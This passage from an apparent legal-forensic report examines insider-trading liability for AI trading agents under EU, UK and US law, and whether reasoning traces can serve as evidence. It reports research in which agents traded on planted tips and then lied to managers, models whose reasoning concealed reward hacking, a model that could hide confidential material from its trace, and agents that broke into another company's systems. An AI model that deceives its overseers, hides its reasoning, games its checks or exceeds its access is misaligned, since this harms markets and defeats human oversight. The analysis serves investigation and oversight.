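An authority that finds someone broke the prohibition may still not be able to punish them. The judges in *Spector* recognized that administrative fines for insider dealing can be severe enough to count as criminal penalties under human-rights law. According to Poelzig and Dittrich, German law requires fault for both fines and criminal punishment. They conclude that if people cannot predict an opaque agent's decisions, the authorities may be unable to prove intent, recklessness or even negligence.

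This conclusion is too broad for negligence. Someone at the firm in Case 2 could have foreseen that an agent with access to deal documents might trade on the information in them, although nobody there could have predicted that it would buy those 10,000 shares. Where national law permits fines for negligence, the firm could be fined in circumstances that would not amount to fraud in the United States.

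Criminal liability is less likely. A separate EU directive from 2014 requires criminal penalties for serious market abuse committed with intent. Kinander argues that prosecutors must prove intent and cannot rely on the *Spector* presumption. The employee in Case 1 could be convicted under that standard, but nobody in the other three cases intended to trade on the bid.

### Duties that apply before any trade

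Some EU rules apply whether or not an agent trades on inside information. Under Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, a firm that trades by algorithm must have effective controls to ensure its systems "cannot be used for any purpose that is contrary to" MAR. A regulator could therefore object to the open drive in Case 2 before the agent found anything. The customer in Case 4 is not an investment firm, so this duty would not normally apply to them.

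The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, explained how it interprets these duties in February 2026. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) is not binding, but it gives firms little room to blame their software:

- A system can count as algorithmic trading even if a human approves every order, as long as an algorithm sets at least one feature of the order, such as its price or timing.
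- A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with MiFID II and its detailed technical rules.
- The firm must be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions.
- Retraining a machine-learning component may be a material change, after which the firm has to test the system again.

Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a law firm's summary of the briefing, adds that ESMA expects firms to consider the risks of trading signals from generative AI when they design the controls that check orders before they reach the market. These controls mainly catch orders that are too large, too frequent or badly priced. An order for 10,000 shares at the market price would probably pass, even if the agent placed it because of the memo.

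The EU's AI Act adds little. Its strictest requirements, which include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. Poelzig and Dittrich explain that lawmakers deliberately left securities trading out of that category because financial law already regulated it. Those rules, however, date from 2014 and were written for simpler algorithms. ESMA notes that the list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually, and that an AI system intended to interact directly with people may have to meet transparency requirements.

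### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept its own version of MAR after leaving the EU. Its Article 9, *Legitimate behaviour*, contains the same defense for firms, so Poelzig and Dittrich's argument could be made there too. British courts would not have to follow EU rulings on it, however.

The Criminal Justice Act 1993, which covers criminal insider dealing, is much narrower. Only an individual can commit the offense, and they must know both that they have inside information and that it came from an inside source. They also have a defense if they would have made the same trade without the information. The employee in Case 1 could be convicted, but the firm could not. In Cases 2 to 4, no one had the necessary knowledge.

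The FCA has begun to discuss agents directly. According to a summary on Mondaq, the FCA warned in a 2026 report that multi-agent systems may commit insider trading without human involvement in the execution. That June, in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the FCA's chief executive, Rathi (2026), predicted that agents would support trading in wholesale markets. He said that accountability for regulated activities "must remain clear", but did not say who would be accountable for a trade that nobody chose. He added that the FCA was exploring using agents as a "first responder" to speed up its own monitoring of those markets.

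## What a reasoning trace reveals about why an agent traded

In Case 2 nobody at the firm knows why the agent bought the shares, but the agent may have written a reason in its reasoning trace. The trace can be misleading, because it can omit what influenced the model or include a reason that made no difference. If the agent wrote "the memo makes a bid almost certain, so buy now", it appears to have traded on the memo, but it might have bought the shares anyway. The memo may also have influenced the purchase even if the agent wrote only about earnings and cash flow.

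### How a model produces a trace

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which the model processes all the text so far and scores every possible next token, and the software then picks one and adds it to the text. The software either takes the highest-scoring token or draws one at random, favoring high scores. This cycle produces both the agent's reasoning trace and its trade order.

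The trace comes before the order, so it can affect the order. Once the model has written that a bid is almost certain, it processes those words along with the rest of the text when it writes the order. But that text also includes the memo, which can raise the model's score for "buy" even if the trace never mentions it.

An explanation that the model writes after the order is weaker evidence. Shkolnikov showed why by telling two models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run had produced the same text up to that point, so no run could contain a secret choice of its own. When he then asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten, and when he asked for a reason, the model explained whichever option it had just named. The models could keep a secret choice when there was one, because when he wrote a choice into the instructions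 and asked for it later, they gave it about 99.9% of the probability.

An agent's later account of why it bought shares could be invented in the same way. The text it wrote before placing the order is more useful, because that text could have influenced the order.

Reasoning traces may become less complete. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model work outside the usual step-by-step thinking. An investigator can expect to find less in the trace as a model does more of its work this way.

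### The 2023 trading experiment

Apollo Research's experiment with GPT-4, first published in 2023, is the best-known example of a trace that contradicts an agent's report. According to Manabat, the researchers pressured the agent in three ways. Its manager wrote that the company was doing badly, the agent failed to find safer trades, and a colleague predicted a market downturn. Another employee then passed on a tip about something like a coming merger and warned that trading on it was not allowed.

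When the agent traded anyway, it usually recognized in its reasoning that the trade was unethical and illegal, then weighed the risks and justified going ahead. It left the tip out of its reports to the manager. Poelzig and Dittrich recount that when the researchers asked directly about inside information, the agent denied using any and insisted it had relied on public data.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer models show the same pattern. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the scenario on seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They combined four sets of instructions with five kinds of pressure and ran each combination 100 times per model, for a total of 14,000 runs with agents working alone. Those agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs, and 90.8% of the reports that followed concealed or misrepresented the tip's role.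 When questioned directly, the agents kept up the deception 96.5% of the time.

In one run, Llama-3.1-70B wrote in its private reasoning that it had made its decision "based on insider information". It then told its manager that its algorithms had spotted the shares from market trends. An investigator who saw only the message to the manager would have found an innocent explanation and missed the evidence in the trace that the model had acted on the tip.

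Onyame and colleagues also tested teams of three agents, in which one gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and the third made the trade and reported on it. The teams traded on the tip in 68.2% of runs. An investigator would want all three traces and the messages between the agents, because the agent that places the order may have received the tip only as another agent's recommendation.

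These experiments are better evidence that agents can hide a tip than of how often they would. The researchers designed the pressure to provoke misconduct, and Onyame and colleagues used models well behind the best available in 2026. As Manabat points out, the researchers also knew where to look because they had planted the tip. A compliance officer reviewing real trades would not know which company the tip concerned.

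### Deceptive outputs and deceptive mechanisms

Shkolnikov questions what the 2023 experiment proved. Suppose a program flips one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it will trade and hide the fact. That output is deceptive, even though the program did not hide the trade in order to mislead anyone. Shkolnikov uses the term "deceptive mechanism" only for a system that favors a false answer because of its effect on the person who receives it.

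To look for such a mechanism, Shkolnikov rebuilt the trading scenario for two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In the text, an agent called Alpha had received a merger tip and bought 2,000 shares. Alpha's manager, Amy, then asked a yes-or-no question about whether it had known in advance. He measured the model's preference for concealment as the false answer's share of the combined probability of the true and false answers. If the false answer had a probability of 30% and the true one 20%, the preference would be 60%.

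He then changed one fact at a time. When Amy did not already know about the tip, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. This is evidence of a deceptive mechanism, since a lie can only mislead someone who doesn't know the truth. But the size of the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen when the honest answer was "yes", and 8 and 1 when it was "no".

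Another experiment compared giving the models a motive to conceal their source with also telling them what lie to tell. In one version, Shkolnikov told the model to preserve the gains and warned it that naming a nonpublic source would reverse the trade. In the other, he also told it to present the purchase as the result of public analysis. That extra instruction raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. When the models reasoned in writing first, the increases were about 36 and 29 points. Unlike most of his experiments, this one was not preregistered, meaning he had not publicly committed to its design and analysis beforehand.

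Shkolnikov concludes that even finding a deceptive mechanism in a model does not show that the aim to deceive is the model's own, because that aim could have come from the prompt or from training. This matters for arguments that courts should recognize intent in a model, but less for explaining why an agent traded, because Shkolnikov wrote the purchase into the scenario himself and studied only what the model said about it afterwards.

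His results do suggest caution about an agent's denials, which are evidence about how the agent reports and only indirectly about the purchase. A false answer to a compliance officer may depend on how the officer phrased the question, or on chance. In a separate test with an equipment log, the models sometimes gave a false answer even though they had assigned the true one a higher probability, because the software happened to draw the less likely token. An agent might also deny having seen a memo that made no difference to its trade.

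### How often traces mention what influenced the model

Researchers call the degree to which a trace reports what caused the output its faithfulness. They usually test it with hints. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of open-weight models, DeepSeek R1 mentioned it in only 39% of such cases. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better.

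Even so, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, mentioned such cues significantly more often than models without that training.

Results from 2026 are higher, but they vary with the method. *Lie to Me* reports an overall faithfulness of 69.7% when another AI model judged the traces and 82.6% when an automated pipeline based partly on keywords did. It puts DeepSeek R1 at 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Anthropic's test. Both studies tested R1, so most of that difference probably comes from the questions, the hints and the way of judging the traces. An expert who tells a court that a model's traces are "75% faithful" should therefore have to explain the method behind that figure.

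The trace is nevertheless a much better source than the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight model:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the trace but not in the answer | 55.4% |
| In both | 32.3% |
| In the answer but not in the trace | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The hint appeared in about 88% of the traces and about 33% of the answers. The gap was wider for some models. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found the hint in 93% of the traces of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B and in none of its answers. If a firm keeps only the short justification that its agent attaches to each order, it may be discarding most of the evidence.

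A hint in an exam question differs from a confidential memo, however. No law forbids using a hint, so a model has less reason to have learned to hide that it used one. The memo is also far longer, and the agent may read it many steps before it trades.

### Google's training accident

Training can make traces less informative without making the model behave any better. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means getting credit for a task by exploiting the way the software grades it, instead of doing the work.

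During the run, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused it to mention them less. The penalized run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

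A trading firm could repeat this mistake with good intentions if it trains its agent on past trades and penalizes the agent whenever its trace mentions a confidential document. The agent could learn to avoid such documents or just to stop mentioning them, and the firm's compliance reports would improve in either case.

A trace can also give a false account of why the agent acted. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to cheat on their tasks during training. When the training included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, they still learned to cheat, but their traces described solving the problem honestly. In Case 2, the equivalent would be a trace containing sensible analysis of public filings, followed by a purchase that the agent made because of the memo.

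Instructions might have a similar effect to training. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. If a deployer told such a model to keep confidential material out of its reasoning, the model might leave the material out of the trace and still make the same trade.

### Why a silent trace proves less than one that cites the tip

If a trace lists the tip as a reason to buy, that is usually stronger evidence that the agent used the tip than leaving it out is evidence that the agent didn't. A tip can influence a model in many ways without appearing in the trace. It is less common for a model to list a tip that had no influence, although this might happen when the model lists every argument for a purchase it would have made anyway.

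A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that before reading the trace, an investigator thinks the memo is as likely as not to have caused the purchase. Suppose also that an agent the memo had not influenced would still cite it 5% of the time. The 5% is invented, while the other rates in the table come from the research above and concern exam hints and shortcuts, not trades.

| Source of the rate | How often an influenced model mentions the influence | Chance that the memo caused the trade if the trace cites it | Chance if the trace is silent |
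|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Models Know But Don't Say* | 88% | 95% | 11% |
| Google's training run, at the end | 64% | 93% | 28% |
| Anthropic's 2025 test of DeepSeek R1 | 39% | 89% | 39% |

When the trace cites the memo, the chance that the memo influenced the trade is about 90% or more in every row. When the trace doesn't mention the memo, the chance ranges from 11% to 39%, and the investigator would seldom know which row applied to the agent. The omission is good evidence of innocence only if the model's traces reliably include what influences it. A citation would also be weaker evidence if models often cited things that made no difference. If the invented 5% rate for such citations were 20%, the chances in the third column would fall to between 66% and 81%.

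Some traces are ambiguous about why the agent traded. An agent might write that it has seen a memo containing inside information, must not use it, and will buy because the shares look cheap on public figures. This shows that the agent had access to the memo, but not whether it would have found the shares cheap without it.

### Re-running the agent without the tip

An investigator can test that directly by running the agent again without the memo. Researchers already use similar methods. *why do models task game*, a model forensics study, changed how closely models believed their work was being checked, and this changed DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to game its tasks. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes judging an autonomous system's intention after an accident by generating alternative versions of the events. His method requires a mathematical model of the system's surroundings,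 which is easier to build for a car near a pedestrian than for a stock market.

Suppose investigators in Case 2 restore the agent to the moment before it found the memo. They run it 100 times with the memo on the drive and 100 times without. It buys the shares in 88 of the runs with the memo and 6 of those without.

The 6 purchases without the memo show how often the agent would have bought anyway. At most, then, 6 of the 88 purchases with the memo would have happened without it, and at least 82 needed it. The probability that the memo was necessary for a given purchase is therefore at least

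(0.88 − 0.06) / 0.88 = 0.93, or 93%.

Now suppose instead that the agent buys in 55 of 100 runs with the memo and 48 of 100 without it. The lower limit is (0.55 − 0.48) / 0.55, or 13%. In theory, the true figure could be much higher, because the memo could have put the agent off buying in some runs while prompting it to buy in others. The agent didn't buy in 52 of the runs without the memo, so the memo could have been necessary for as many as 52 of the 55 purchases, or 95%. With a range of 13% to 95%, the investigators can't conclude that the memo was probably irrelevant. If they can assume that the memo never discourages a purchase, which is reasonable for news of a takeover bid at a higher price, the lower limit becomes the actual estimate.

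With 100 runs of each kind, a gap of 7 purchases could easily be due to chance, and the investigators would need perhaps 1,000 runs of each to be confident that it was real. The gap between 88 and 6 purchases is far too large to be due to chance. Even if the true rates were 80% and 12.5%, roughly the least favorable values that the results allow, the lower limit would still be 84%.

### What the re-run test assumes

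The arithmetic is simple, but the result is reliable only if the runs differ in nothing but the memo and start before the agent read it. If the investigators delete the memo but keep the trace that follows, the agent may read its own summary of the bid and buy again. Notes in its memory or a file name that reveals the bid can cause the same problem.

Whoever reruns the agent without the secret has to remove every copy of it at once. If an email on the drive also revealed the bid and only the memo were removed, the agent might still buy in 88 of 100 runs. The lower limit on the probability that inside information caused the purchase would then be zero, even though it did.

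They also have to decide what counts as the same trade. An agent might buy 2,000 shares without the memo and 10,000 after reading it. Counting purchases would miss this difference because the agent buys in both versions, but comparing the size, price and timing of the orders would reveal it.

Finally, the test is informative only if the agent behaves in it as it did in the market. The agent might not if it can tell that the orders are simulated or the date is wrong. The result also shows only what the agent generally does in that situation, so the one real purchase could still have been among the few that would have happened anyway.

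For any of this to be possible, somebody must have kept:

- the exact version of the model, and the settings that control how the software picks tokens;
- the agent's instructions, its memory, and the software that connected it to its tools;
- everything it read, in order, including search results, prices and news as they stood at the time;
- its traces, messages and orders, with the time of each.

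In his own experiments, Shkolnikov also recorded a digital fingerprint of each model's parameters, the versions of the software that ran it, and the hardware, so that others could repeat his work. He could do this because he ran open-weight models on equipment he controlled. The customer in Case 4 probably uses a model that runs on the developer's computers, and the developer may have replaced it by the time anyone investigates.

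### Why the test is harder in Case 3

In Case 3 the agent's text contains no memo to remove, so the investigators would have to compare the model with one trained without the memo. If the firm had further trained an existing model on its own documents, the investigators could repeat only that further training without the memo, which might be affordable. If the memo had been part of a large model's original training, they would have to train the whole model again without it.

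The investigators would need several models trained with the memo and several trained without it, because training involves chance, and two models that learned from identical data can still trade differently. If the original model bought in 88 runs out of 100 and a single model retrained without the memo bought in 6, the memo might explain the gap, but so might chance in training. More runs of the same two models would not show which explanation was right. The investigators would also have to find every email and draft that repeated the memo's contents, because a model could have learned about the bid from any of them.

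The reasoning trace is unlikely to show whether the agent relied on the memo, because knowledge from the memo could appear in the trace as an ordinary opinion that the company looks like a takeover target. Whoever has the burden of proof would have to pay for retraining. In the United States that is the SEC, but in the European Union it could be the firm.

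## Reasoning traces as evidence in court

Suppose the SEC sues the firm in Case 2, and the logs show that the agent wrote "the memo says a bid is coming; buy now" just before placing the order. A judge would probably let a jury see that line, because some of the Federal Rules of Evidence are easy to satisfy and others apply only to statements by people. But the line is about why software bought the shares, and the SEC also has to prove what a person knew.

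### What the line helps to prove

Evidence is relevant under Rule 401 if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The line is strong evidence that the agent had read the memo. It is good evidence that the agent used the memo, though models sometimes list reasons that made no difference to their decisions. It shows almost nothing about what anyone at the firm knew, unless someone there read the line. If the firm asks, Rule 105 requires the judge to tell jurors which of these purposes they may use the line for.

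The firm could also object under Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Traces are often in the first person and can sound like confessions. In Apollo Research's experiment, GPT-4 acknowledged that its trade was illegal before making it, and jurors who read a similar trace might blame the firm for a guilty mind that no one there had. A judge would probably address that risk by instructing the jury rather than excluding the trace, since it may be the only record of how the agent reached its decision.

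### Why a trace is probably not hearsay

Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Witnesses generally cannot repeat it, because the other side cannot cross-examine whoever made it. Rule 801 defines a statement as an assertion by a person, and no person wrote the trace, which suggests that the trace is not hearsay. Furman, the judge who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, gives a different reason in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Furman considers the hearsay rule "likely to be inapplicable" because cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

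A person did write the memo, so it would be hearsay if the SEC offered it to prove that the bidder was planning a bid. But the SEC can offer it only to show what the agent had read, which is not hearsay.

The trace is not hearsay, so the SEC does not need to call it the firm's own admission to overcome a hearsay objection. The SEC might still do so under Rule 801(d)(2), which prevents a party from raising a hearsay objection to its own statements, or to those of its "agent or employee" on matters within the scope of the job. Calling the trace an admission would not settle the case, because the firm could still argue that the trace was wrong.

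The admission argument would matter if the definition of hearsay changed. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes extending it to statements by AI, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Bellin is concerned that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Under his proposal, the SEC would need an existing exception or exclusion to admit the trace. It could argue that a trading agent is the firm's "agent" under Rule 801(d)(2), although courts have always used that word for people and companies. It could also use the exception for statements of a speaker's present motive, intent or plan, which fits a statement like "buy now" fairly well. If a manager had forwarded the trace with approval, the SEC could argue that the firm had adopted the statement as its own.

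### Authentication

The SEC must also show that the text is this agent's trace. Under Rule 901(a), the SEC needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the trace is authentic. An engineer could testify about how the software records traces, or a qualified person could certify the record in writing under Rule 902(13), which usually makes a live witness unnecessary.

A party can also authenticate a trace under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". It is unclear what has to be accurate, because the logging software may have copied every word correctly even though the words are wrong about why the model traded. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that the rule confuses authentication with reliability, and a warning that abolishing it could make simpler machine evidence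 harder to authenticate. Furman's committee treats authentication and reliability separately. In its view, the other side can still object that the output is unreliable when there is a certificate under Rule 902(13).

The firm might claim that someone altered the log, which is an easily edited text file. The SEC could answer with a matching copy from the model's developer, or with a digital fingerprint that the software recorded at the time. The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for suspected AI fabrications. A party alleging fabrication would first have to produce evidence of it, and the party offering the item would then have to prove that it was more likely than not authentic. The draft suits faked videos better than traces, because generative AI also produces genuine traces. The committee is keeping it in reserve, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported dealing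 with deepfakes.

### Proposed Rule 707

An authentic trace may still misrepresent why the agent traded. Rule 702 requires a party calling an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. No equivalent rule clearly covers AI output that a party offers without an expert, so the committee proposed Rule 707.

Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a law firm's account, reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the rule, with the Justice Department dissenting. That version covered "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it, and applied the standards of Rule 702 to it. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026, and the responses were mixed:

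- The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), because the existing rules on experts already handle sophisticated computer analysis.
- WLF (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, objected that "machine-generated evidence" was so vague that, taken literally, it included a computer printout.
- One witness, whose testimony U.S. Courts published, had searched for cases in which someone offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert, and by January 2026 had found none.
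- Others feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the reply of Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, that "the status quo already allows this".

The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* supports the rule on the ground that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony.

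In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft to cover "a product of artificial intelligence". The party offering such evidence would have to establish that it:

1. will help the judge or jury decide the facts;
2. is based on sufficient facts or data;
3. is the product of reliable principles and methods;
4. reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case.

The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. That party would also have to give the other side notice.

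The committee did not release this draft for comment. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule is necessary. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. A court that tried Case 2 in the next few years would almost certainly do so without Rule 707.

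Even if the rule took effect, it might not apply to traces. It covers only output that would be expert testimony if a witness gave it, and a human trader who testified "I bought because of the memo" would be an ordinary witness describing their own reasons. The firm could reply that it takes expertise to say what caused a neural network's output. That reply is persuasive if the SEC offers the line about the memo as a true explanation of the purchase, but weak if the SEC offers it only to show which words were in the agent's text before the order. The rule would more clearly cover the output of an AI tool that searched 50,000 traces and concluded that the memo had caused the trade.

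Judges can still use the questions suggested in the committee's note on the draft, which cover what records a system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce its output, and whether tests have validated it in circumstances similar to the case. Most tests of faithfulness use hints in exam questions, so they would be poor validation for a trading agent.

### What an expert could add

Rule 702 already applies if the SEC calls an expert to explain the trace. An expert who just read the line to jurors and told them that the model "knew" about the bid would add little, because jurors can read the line themselves. An expert who had re-run the agent with and without the memo would be more useful, though the firm's expert would probably challenge how closely the re-run matched the original conditions.

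Two further limits apply in criminal cases. Rule 704(b) bars experts from giving an opinion on whether the defendant had the mental state that the crime requires. Read literally, the rule would let an expert say that the agent meant to hide the trade, because the agent is not the defendant, but a judge might worry that jurors would attribute that intent to the human defendant. The second limit is the defendant's right to confront witnesses. Furman describes *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that an expert had violated this right by disclosing another analyst's testimonial statements. Prosecutors would therefore be wise to call the person who ran the tests rather than a colleague who read the results.

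### From the agent's use to a person's knowledge

If the jury accepts all this evidence, the SEC has proved that the memo caused the purchase. It must still prove that a person had scienter when the trade took place. The agent might have written at 10:02 that it was relying on the memo and bought the shares at 10:03, while everyone at the firm was in a meeting. To connect the trace to a person, the SEC needs evidence that someone read it, or knew what it would contain, before the agent bought the shares.

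Suppose the agent splits its purchase into ten orders of 1,000 shares. After the third, the firm's surveillance software sends an alert. A compliance officer opens it, reads "the memo says a bid is coming; buy now", and lets the other seven orders go ahead. From then on, a person knows the secret and knows that the agent is trading on it. Those seven orders account for $84,000 of the $120,000 profit, and the SEC's case on them looks much like an ordinary insider trading case, provided the officer could have stopped the agent.

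If the officer reads the trace only after the tenth order, that does not show that the officer knew of the agent's reasoning when it bought the shares. Keeping the shares is not a trade, and by the time the agent sells them the bid is public. Letting a finished trade stand is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems. Still, it could suggest that the officer had expected the trade, and it would be very damaging if the agent later traded on another memo, because the firm could no longer say it was unaware of the risk.

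An alert that nobody opened shows only that the information was available. But if an employee had closed a hundred similar alerts within seconds, the SEC could argue recklessness. An employee who had switched off alerts for the deals folder might have been willfully blind. Surveillance systems often record who opened an alert and when, so these logs may matter more to the SEC than the trace. Michael and colleagues advise firms to ask, before giving an AI tool access to nonpublic information, whether compliance staff can review its outputs and whether surveillance can detect trades connected to restricted information. A firm that can do both is better able to stop a bad trade, but it also creates records of what its employees knew.

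The trace might also mention a person, for example "as the desk head asked, check the deals folder first". The SEC should treat that as a lead, because a trace can be wrong about the model's instructions. The log of what the desk head typed is better evidence, and the ordinary hearsay rules apply to it because it is a person's own statement.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a more systematic way to trace responsibility from an AI system to people. The method would treat the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. A graph would then link the system to its developers, deployers and users. The paper applies the method to five examples, including a car collision and a price-fixing cartel, but none involves securities fraud. In Case 2, the graph could show who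 connected the drive and who wrote the agent's instructions, but not what those people knew.

### Who holds the trace

A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep every reasoning trace, but one that rents a model may have only the order and a summary of the reasoning, because some developers do not show customers the full trace. In Case 4, the customer may see only a notification that the agent has bought shares.

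A summary of a reasoning trace is a poor substitute for the full trace. Under Rule 1002, a party must normally produce the original document to prove its contents. Rule 1004 allows other evidence if no court process can obtain the original, or if the original no longer exists and the party offering the evidence did not destroy it in bad faith. The SEC could therefore use the summary if the developer had deleted the full trace, but another model may have written that summary and might have left out the memo. If the full trace still exists, the SEC can subpoena it.

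Courts have already ordered an AI developer to hand over chat records. In a copyright case brought by news publishers and authors, a federal judge in New York upheld an order for OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. The plaintiffs had asked for 120 million, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The judge found that the order adequately balanced users' privacy against the logs' relevance. In March 2026 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. These orders concerned what ChatGPT told its users, but similar reasoning could extend to stored reasoning traces. An SEC request for one agent's records over a few days would be much smaller.

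Someone without subpoena power can see an agent's reasoning traces only if the operator is willing to share them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI for the agents' traces. Ticong (2026) points out in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* that the target of such an attack sees only what happened on its own systems, while the operator has the fuller record. When Ticong wrote, OpenAI had promised a technical report but had not agreed to publish the traces. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* how OpenAI later let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for a total of six days. Unless it sued, the bidder in Case 2 would be in much the same position as Hugging Face, because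 the evidence that the agent misused the bidder's memo would be on the firm's computers or the developer's.

Privilege is unlikely to keep an ordinary trace out of court. In *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), Judge Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, considered about 31 documents recording Bradley Heppner's exchanges with Claude. Heppner, a securities-fraud defendant, had used Claude to outline his defense after learning that he was a target of the investigation. Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not apply, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose what users typed. The documents were not protected work product either, because Heppner's lawyers had not told him to make them. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* contrasts this with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which another court protected material that a litigant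 had prepared with AI.

An agent writes its trace to trade, not to get legal advice or prepare for a lawsuit, so the firm in Case 2 would have even less basis for claiming protection than Heppner had. If the firm's lawyers later ordered a re-run of the agent to prepare a defense, those results would have a better chance of protection. The customer in Case 4 should not expect protection for a message asking the agent whether the purchase was legal. *Heppner* concerned whether the government could read the documents, though, not whether a jury could rely on what Claude had written.

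### Record-keeping rules

Some firms must keep trading records even if nobody has sued them. SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 require broker-dealers to keep a record of each order, and communications relating to their business, for at least three years. Rule 204-2 requires registered investment advisers to keep records of their orders, and written communications about recommendations and trades, generally for five years.

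These rules clearly cover the order that the agent in Case 2 sends to a broker, if the firm is a registered adviser. It is debatable whether they cover the trace. A trace that stays inside the software resembles a trader's private thoughts more than a communication. If the agent sends its reasoning to a portfolio manager to justify the purchase, that message looks like an ordinary business record. Messages between two of the firm's agents fall in between, because they are written communications but no person sends or receives them.

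Rule 204-2 also requires the order record to identify the person who recommended the trade and the person who placed it. In Case 2, there may be no such person for either role. If the firm enters the name of the employee who supervises the agent, the SEC could later use that entry as evidence of who was responsible. The customer in Case 4 has no such recordkeeping duties, and the customer's broker may have a record of the order without having received the trace.

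### Deleting a trace

A firm that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence. Suppose the developer deletes traces after 30 days, and the SEC's first letter reaches the firm 10 days after the purchase. The firm then has 20 days to save its copies or ask the developer to keep them. Routine deletion before anyone expected a lawsuit would not normally break this duty, though it could still break a record-keeping rule.

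If the firm fails to preserve the trace and it can't be replaced, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge order measures to repair the harm to the SEC's case. The judge must find that the firm meant to deprive the SEC of the trace before telling jurors to presume it was unfavorable to the firm. Destroying the trace to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

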